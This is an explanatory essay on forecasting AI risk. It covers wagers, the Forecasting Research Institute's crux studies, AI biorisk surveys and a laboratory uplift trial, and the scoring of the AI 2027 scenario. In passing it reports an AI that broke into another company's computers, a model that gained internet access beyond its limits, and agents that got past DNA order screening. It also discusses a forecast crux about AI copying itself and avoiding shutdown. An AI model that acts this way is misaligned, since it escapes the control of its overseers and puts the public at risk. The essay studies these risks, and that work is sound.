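A much smaller bet is more directly about the danger. A reader who commented on the 2017 bet said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. The reader could collect if he won, because the payment is due only if people are still alive. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought this outcome was less than 1% likely. But he could have thought so either because he expected such an AI to kill everyone or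 because he expected nobody to build one.

People could also bet on lesser harms, as Rees and Pinker did. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025) that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares made no testable predictions about AI systems that exist before superintelligence, and argued that people rarely if ever catch today's systems plotting against humanity. The two sides could have bet on whether an AI company would report within a year that one of its systems had broken into another company's computers without permission. By August 2026, Meta had reported such a break-in (*Open Thread 446*). The bet would have paid out, but its value as a test would have depended on the odds. If both sides had thought a break-in likely, neither would have had much reason to change their mind about extinction.

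## Structured disagreement between AI risk forecasters

Yudkowsky and Christiano had to search for a prediction they disagreed on before they could bet, and the one they found had little to do with catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised the same kind of search on a larger scale, with paid participants, moderators and a method for scoring the questions.

### The 2022 tournament

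The work began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's four stages encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts, but the two groups hardly persuaded each other about AI. The median AI expert finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

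By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal score that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts had given it 8.6%. On three tests of language models, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

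If these four questions were independent, the combined results would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The true ratio is much smaller because the questions were far from independent. A single unexpected leap in language models could have produced all four results.

The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts made larger errors on both. Across all resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So far, the track records give little reason to trust either side's forecasts for 2100.

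### Eleven against eleven

Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the superforecasters had spent too little time on the arguments for AI risk, or had not heard them explained well. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for AI safety research, funded the project.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the other side, they wanted 11 people likely to put it above 10%. They started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

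Participants worked on the project for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. On each call, both had to summarise the other's view before proposing cruxes.

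The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median credence in catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small shift among the concerned participants had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, just before the project began.

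Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a closing survey, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other camp had written for itself. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one notable exception. The sceptics left out the concerned camp's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, which makes survival look unlikely when the probabilities are multiplied together. The sceptics tended to start from the opposite assumption, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, so the same multiplication made extinction look unlikely.

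### From 250 ideas to one shared crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked participants for a "flash" forecast that took about ten minutes. They then developed four questions in more detail and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. All but one of the questions were due to resolve around 2030.

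For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be "yes" and their credence in catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these figures and each participant's current credence in catastrophe to calculate what that credence would be after a "no". They ranked the questions by value of information for each participant and by value of discrimination for each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

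The best shared crux was about METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: devise effective ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Counting both its flash and hour-long versions, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with seven for the runner-up.

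Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair whose score was the median, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence if METR finds all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Credence if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

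Using a compromise probability of 22% for the finding, they expect the gap to narrow by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The 21.48 seems to come from applying the percentage fall in their measure of disagreement to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7. Either way, answering the best question that 22 people found in two months is expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

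Blake's view would barely change whether or not METR found the three abilities by the deadline. The gap between Blake and Yael would widen if METR found them, and would narrow only if the deadline passed without a finding and Yael became less worried.

Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but saw only a 1% chance of one. Some concerned forecasters thought a positive finding would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had expected, while others would be reassured that evaluators were catching these abilities in time.

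The answers to this question contain all five parts of a complete commitment, unlike any of the historical warnings. But the participants are anonymous, so in 2031 only the researchers will be able to check whether Blake and Yael did what they said they would.

### What would move each camp

The first four questions below were the top cruxes for the concerned camp and the last five were the top cruxes for the sceptics, ranked by median value of information. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not average out as one person's would.

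| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: credence in catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: credence in catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
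| METR finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
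| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The US and China join an international body on AI safety standards | 25% | 17% / 22% | 15% | 0.10% / 0.12% |

The concerned forecasters mostly wanted to know whether anyone would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see evidence that an AI would seek power or could kill everyone, both of which they doubted.

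The top crux for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, reasoning that if people whose judgment they trust have changed their minds by 2030, something must have convinced them. This is sensible, but it makes a poor disconfirmation criterion because it does not specify what the evidence would be.

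Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. This question was therefore expected to widen the gap between the camps more than any other. The concerned forecasters thought the researchers would probably stay worried, and in that case would become slightly more worried themselves, while the sceptics' forecasts would stay the same.

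Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp:

- whether US economic growth would average 4% a year
- whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps
- whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems
- whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI
- whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation
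- whether experts in other fields would come to expect that tendency

People often cite economic growth and demonstrations of this kind in arguments about AI risk, so the low scores for both are surprising. The wording may explain the demonstrations' low score. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended entirely on who judged it. Both camps took instrumental convergence itself seriously.

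### Problems with the wording

The METR question has a similar weakness. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding being deactivated" requires. It might be enough for an AI to rent space from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever somebody deleted an old one. Or the AI might have to break into secure computing centres and run there undetected, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The first could happen years before the second, and whichever organisation does the testing sets the standard.

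Vague wording can also make forecasters seem to disagree when they don't. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a program that meets the definition on a technicality. They would give different credences in the risk conditional on a "yes", even though they might react identically to the same event.

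In a separate comment on the summary, a reader thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were about five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction confusing. Rosenberg and colleagues checked part of this by asking about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

The answers also seem to have been unstable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised their credence in catastrophe to 37% if this happened. When the concerned participants spent an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, lower than their credence without the disasters. One person said 90% and another 6%.

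People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned forecasters mostly expected particular AI policies to have little effect, but several lowered their risk estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

### Where the cruxes stand at the end of 2026

One of the 33 flash questions has already resolved positively. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, which the sceptics had thought more likely (20%) than the concerned had (10%). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. Neither camp had expected this to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned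 would have been slightly less worried if it did, at 20% instead of 24%.

The METR question is open for another four years, and no evaluator seems to have announced a finding that covers all three abilities. Some evidence points toward such a finding. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without help in every completed run. But nobody was defending the network, and breaking in is only part of what an AI would need to do to survive outside its developer's control.

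The question about a developer disabling a power-seeking system is harder to settle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an 11-day pause in training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. A judge would have to decide whether the model was evading its developer's limits and whether a pause counts as an attempt to disable it. The ruling would matter because the median sceptic in 2023 gave this event a 5% chance.

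None of the major powers has declared war on another. The two questions about peers changing their minds will stay open until somebody surveys the superforecasters and the five researchers.

### Why the arguments moved so few people

Much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing. But the concerned put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it later. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450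 among the sceptics.

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, lists broader differences between the two sides. Sceptics expect gradual change and resilient societies, and the two sides also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate.

Online commenters disagreed about whether it is evidence against the case for AI risk that the sceptics hardly changed their forecasts. A superforecaster argued that a long argument is probably weak if careful people study it for weeks and remain unconvinced. Another commenter replied that the researchers had chosen these people because they were unconvinced. This objection is strong, but it doesn't remove all of the evidence. One of the two subject experts among the sceptics pointed out that they could have started with low forecasts and still raised them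 by a few points if they had seen holes in their thinking. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were not selected for their views on AI, had not changed their forecasts much either.

Unfamiliarity may matter more among AI experts in general. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool people can control and switch off, and the other that advanced AI is an agent that will develop drives of its own. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

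Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their beliefs. The 2023 sceptics are a better test of whether more reading would help. After a median of 80 hours, their median credence had risen by 0.02 percentage points.

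### Does near-term evidence matter, or were the questions poor?

A version of the 2023 study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The cruxes it found were weak, possibly because nothing observable by 2030 bears much on the dispute, or because its 22 participants did not think of the right questions.

The difference in timing favours the first explanation. A quiet 2030 would not surprise someone who expects AI to overtake humanity in 2450, or many people who expect it in 2045. The mathematics result also supports this explanation slightly, because AI reached a milestone that both camps had thought unlikely, yet by their own figures the gap between them should hardly change.

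But the 5% figure understates how useful near-term evidence is. Neither Blake nor Yael can expect their own credence to change on average, so the expected gap between them shrinks only because the compromise probability of a METR finding (22%) is lower than Yael's (31.5%). If both had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not have changed, even if the answer would have moved one of them a long way. A question can therefore score well only if people disagree about how likely the event is and at least one of them would change their mind because of it. The score also averages over outcomes, so it hides the tenfold increase that the median sceptic said they would make in the unlikely event of a positive finding.

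There are also signs that better questions exist. The METR question was expected to remove 23% of the disagreement between one pair, and a question about AI writing and releasing better AI without permission was expected to remove 22% for another. Each person spent only ten minutes on most of the questions. The researchers never asked how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any single event.

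The institute later used conditional trees to look for stronger questions. An expert names an event that would change their estimate of the risk, then names the next most informative events, one for the case where the first event happens and one for the case where it doesn't. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and collected 75 questions this way. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers to some of these questions would change their own estimates. The average question due to be settled by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

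That is a large improvement on the questions forecasters usually ask, but the comparison was not with the 2023 cruxes, and a question that informs superforecasters won't necessarily bring them closer to anyone else. Better questions would probably help some pairs of forecasters a good deal. For the typical pair, most of the gap is likely to last past 2030 whatever questions are asked, because the two forecasters disagree about timing.

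## A forecast of biological risk from AI, tested by a laboratory trial

Most of the 2023 cruxes will not resolve until about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a new group about biological risk, and one of the events it asked about happened within months.

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts then re-estimated this risk under 13 scenarios for what AI models might be able to do by early 2026. In the scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. The median respondent did not expect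 AI to match such a team until after 2030.

### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether someone can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review and a trial on non-experts. About two thirds include an image. Virologists then answered questions in their own specialties and scored 22% on average.

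OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. The survey had set a higher threshold, which was to match the best of five teams of virologists. The institute and SecureBio tested this too and found that o3 had already met it.

This was a good precursor in that it had a numerical threshold and a human score to compare with, and the experts gave their estimates before they knew the result. They expected the result about five years later than it came. Anyone who held the two median figures could not consistently have given the result more than a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

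Another answer makes the 1.5% estimate look less reliable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet the estimate was slightly lower. Medians of different questions need not be exactly consistent, but the experts had probably not thought hard about how much they could learn from a test score.

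The survey also asked about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models' files private and stopped users from talking the models out of their restrictions, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert who expected these safeguards could therefore accept that AI had become dangerously capable and still give a figure close to the original 0.3%.

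### An estimate that stayed at 0.3%

Some months after o3's result, the institute asked a second group of 77 people almost the same question. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, so the fivefold increase that the first group had predicted did not appear. The new question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the estimate should if anything have been higher.

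The second group was made up of different people, who may never have thought the test mattered so much. Some may have assumed that good safeguards would be in place by 2028. Others may have trusted the test less once a model had passed it and no epidemic seemed any closer. The two surveys can't separate these explanations. To do that, the institute would have had to go back to the first group, remind each person of their conditional estimate and ask for a new one.

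### The laboratory trial

The second survey accompanied an experiment on the next step in the argument, which is whether AI that can answer questions can also help somebody do the work. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the help being tested. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

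Seventy-six participants could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

The researchers registered the trial before it began. Their primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the threshold for one task after the trial ended but before they learned who was in which group, and they disclosed the change.

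| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 10% | 7% |

The figures in the top row represent four people with AI and five without. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. But people with AI got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

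Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the forecasters expected

The 77 people in the second survey were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before learning the results they predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their predictions with what happened:

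| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 16% | 8% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts of novices' success rates were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they may have been closer on how much AI helps. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

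Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but by their own count only 40% did.

### The updates foretold and the updates made

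The forecasters had also said how various trial results would affect their estimates, mainly for an imagined repeat in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of those with AI and 5% of those without succeeded, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

These figures imply a larger change than the forecasters made. People who expected 27% of the AI group to succeed should have started at around 0.7%, and a result of 5.2% should have brought them down to about 0.3%, a fall of more than half. Instead, their estimate started at 0.3% and fell by a third. This is only a rough check, since the imagined trial used newer models and the medians combine different people's answers. A proper check would compare the change each person said they would make with the change they made, which can't be done with the published medians.

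The forecasters lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, which was at least the right direction, but by much less than they lowered their estimates of what novices could achieve. A small change can be reasonable, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, whether they can get the materials and whether the authorities stop them. A trial with students doesn't test any of these.

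Their views on the outbreak risk also moved closer together, though this may not be entirely due to the trial's results, because they had also seen one another's forecasts. The 2023 discussions of AI risk produced less convergence.

Respondents in the first survey would have multiplied their estimate by five because of a score on a written test, while those in the second would only have doubled theirs if a trial showed AI multiplying novices' success in a real laboratory by five. The laboratory result is much more direct evidence than the test score, so one of these reactions is probably wrong. The trial suggests it was the first, because the novices had access to the model that had matched the best team of virologists, and it made no clear difference to whether they finished.

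### What the null result can rule out

A null result, one that shows no clear difference, is less informative when the trial had little chance of detecting a real difference. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that one or two participants could substantially change the comparison.

The trial rules out the median forecast of how many novices would succeed with AI. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial gives a much less precise estimate of how far AI improves a novice's chances. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The forecasters' median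 success rates, 27% with AI and 12% without, imply a ratio of 2.25, which falls inside that range.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had doubled the odds, a trial like this would have found no significant effect 64% of the time, compared with about 95% if AI had made no difference. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should have lowered their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the same calculation gives 22%. The actual counts slightly favoured the internet group, which justifies somewhat lower probabilities in both cases.

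The researchers also combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a registered result, but it is the best available estimate of the effect's size. AI probably gives a modest benefit and is unlikely to give a very large one, at least for these people and these models.

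The conditions could have biased the result either way. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours a day, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, notes that the trial addressed only the danger that AI lets novices do work they couldn't otherwise do. It did not test whether AI helps a team of trained biologists do something new, and METR expects a trial of that to be much harder to run.

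### On the screen and at the bench

Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, including the virology test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better on their own than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

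The usual explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another reason, which they and their colleagues found in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. To assemble the DNA, people first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original paper counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

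That is a success rate of 41% at the bench, compared with 21% on the original count. The models had often given wrong advice. The newer models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made several of the same mistakes, and they handled badly worded questions better. Sixty people with AI got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had given all of them a workable plan, and 41% had still succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. The true number would probably have been lower, since the people who found a workable plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest.

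So the trial is weaker evidence about 2026 models than about the models it tested, and there are reasons to expect a larger effect now. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because in their view the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But neither analysis shows that a novice with a 2026 model would finish all three core tasks, so the trial needs to be run again.

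### Waiting for a repeat

The written tests are no longer much use for this. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions have stopped being informative, with recent gains concentrated in the hardest ones. The safeguards also need testing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at getting past DNA order screening, one of the two protections that had brought the experts' estimates back down to 0.4%.

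Some newer trials are too small or too indirect to replace Active Site's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using the new model Beam and half using a rival, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had no comparison group without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

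METR wants large trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. By early December 2026, no one seems to have reported results from a repeat of similar size.

After seeing the first result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 7% is right, there is less than a 1% chance that 12 or more novices in a group of 77 will succeed. A count that high would mean that the forecasters had underestimated AI this time, and by their own figures it should raise their estimates of the outbreak risk.

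## Published AI scenarios scored against events

A scenario is a dated story about how events might unfold. People who publish one can compare it with the news every few months, whereas the biology forecasters had to wait for somebody to run a trial.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027, and by the end of the year the company has built a superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. The authors thought events would probably move more slowly. For most of them, 2027 was close to the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later.

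### Stretching the calendar

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe their four-step method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it or going in an entirely different direction. If events are roughly following it, they estimate how fast and move the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match.

A February 2026 self-assessment of AI 2027 compared 15 of its numerical predictions about 2025 with events and found that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and takes all of 2027. At 65% of the pace, it would start after 32 months and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The assessment also allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moved the jump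 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The score measures how fast events are moving through the scenario, assuming they are following it at all. There were no stated criteria for what would count as a different direction, so a slow year only delays the later dates. Even with a score of 20%, the scenario could have kept every event and placed superintelligence in the late 2030s.

The same can be done for other people's forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says it would have been better if Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, and works out what would have to happen in the years up to 2027 for its forecast to be likely.

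### Weights and baselines

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. They argued that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, so capability deserves more weight. That is sensible, but they explained the choice alongside the results, when they already knew what each method gave.

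The score depends on which version of the forecast is compared with events. METR measures the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. By this measure, progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who use it, was the hardest measure to score. The authors later decided that their starting figure for early 2025 had been too high. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, explained to a reader that they had chosen it before seeing a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI than without it. Suppose they first thought that AI made research 20% faster in early 2025 and would make it 40% faster by the end of the year. If the true figures were 0% and 20%, uplift grew by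 the 20 percentage points they predicted, but measured from the original 20% it did not grow at all. One of the authors told the blog Second Thoughts that a change of this kind was the main reason uplift scored only 17%.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the overall pace of progress as of August 2026 at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, or about 75%. They had removed some old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of the worst misses was among these, a prediction that AI would go from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The actual score was 74.5%. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from removing these predictions.

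### How the forecasts moved

The authors have kept a public record of their forecasts for the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with less speed-up of research before full automation |
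| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 | METR's task length was doubling every four months, not every five and a half |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Better methods, and three of them agreed |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens with a reminder that its authors had promised to revise their timelines in both directions, which they have done.

A good deal of judgement goes into these dates. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation in August used three inputs. AI was making programmers at AI companies *u* = 2 times as fast, the excess over 1 was doubling every *D* = 5 months, and full automation would come at 20 times. The wait is then:

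months = *D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

This gives 21 months, or May 2028. If *u* is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April, and *D* is 3.6, which Kokotajlo derived from the same surveys, the date is June 2027. If *u* is 1.2, the top of a range that METR measured early in the year but thought was too low, and *D* stays at 5, the date is May 2029.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating from uplift, revenue and task length gave roughly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Each author chose how much weight to give each method and adjusted the result by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model.

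### The measures they said they would watch

In February the authors had also named the measures they would follow during 2026. Three of them had clear values in the scenario or the model behind it:

| Measure | Expected by the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion in September |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks | About six hours, if Todd's forecast for the end of the year holds |
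| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | Disputed |

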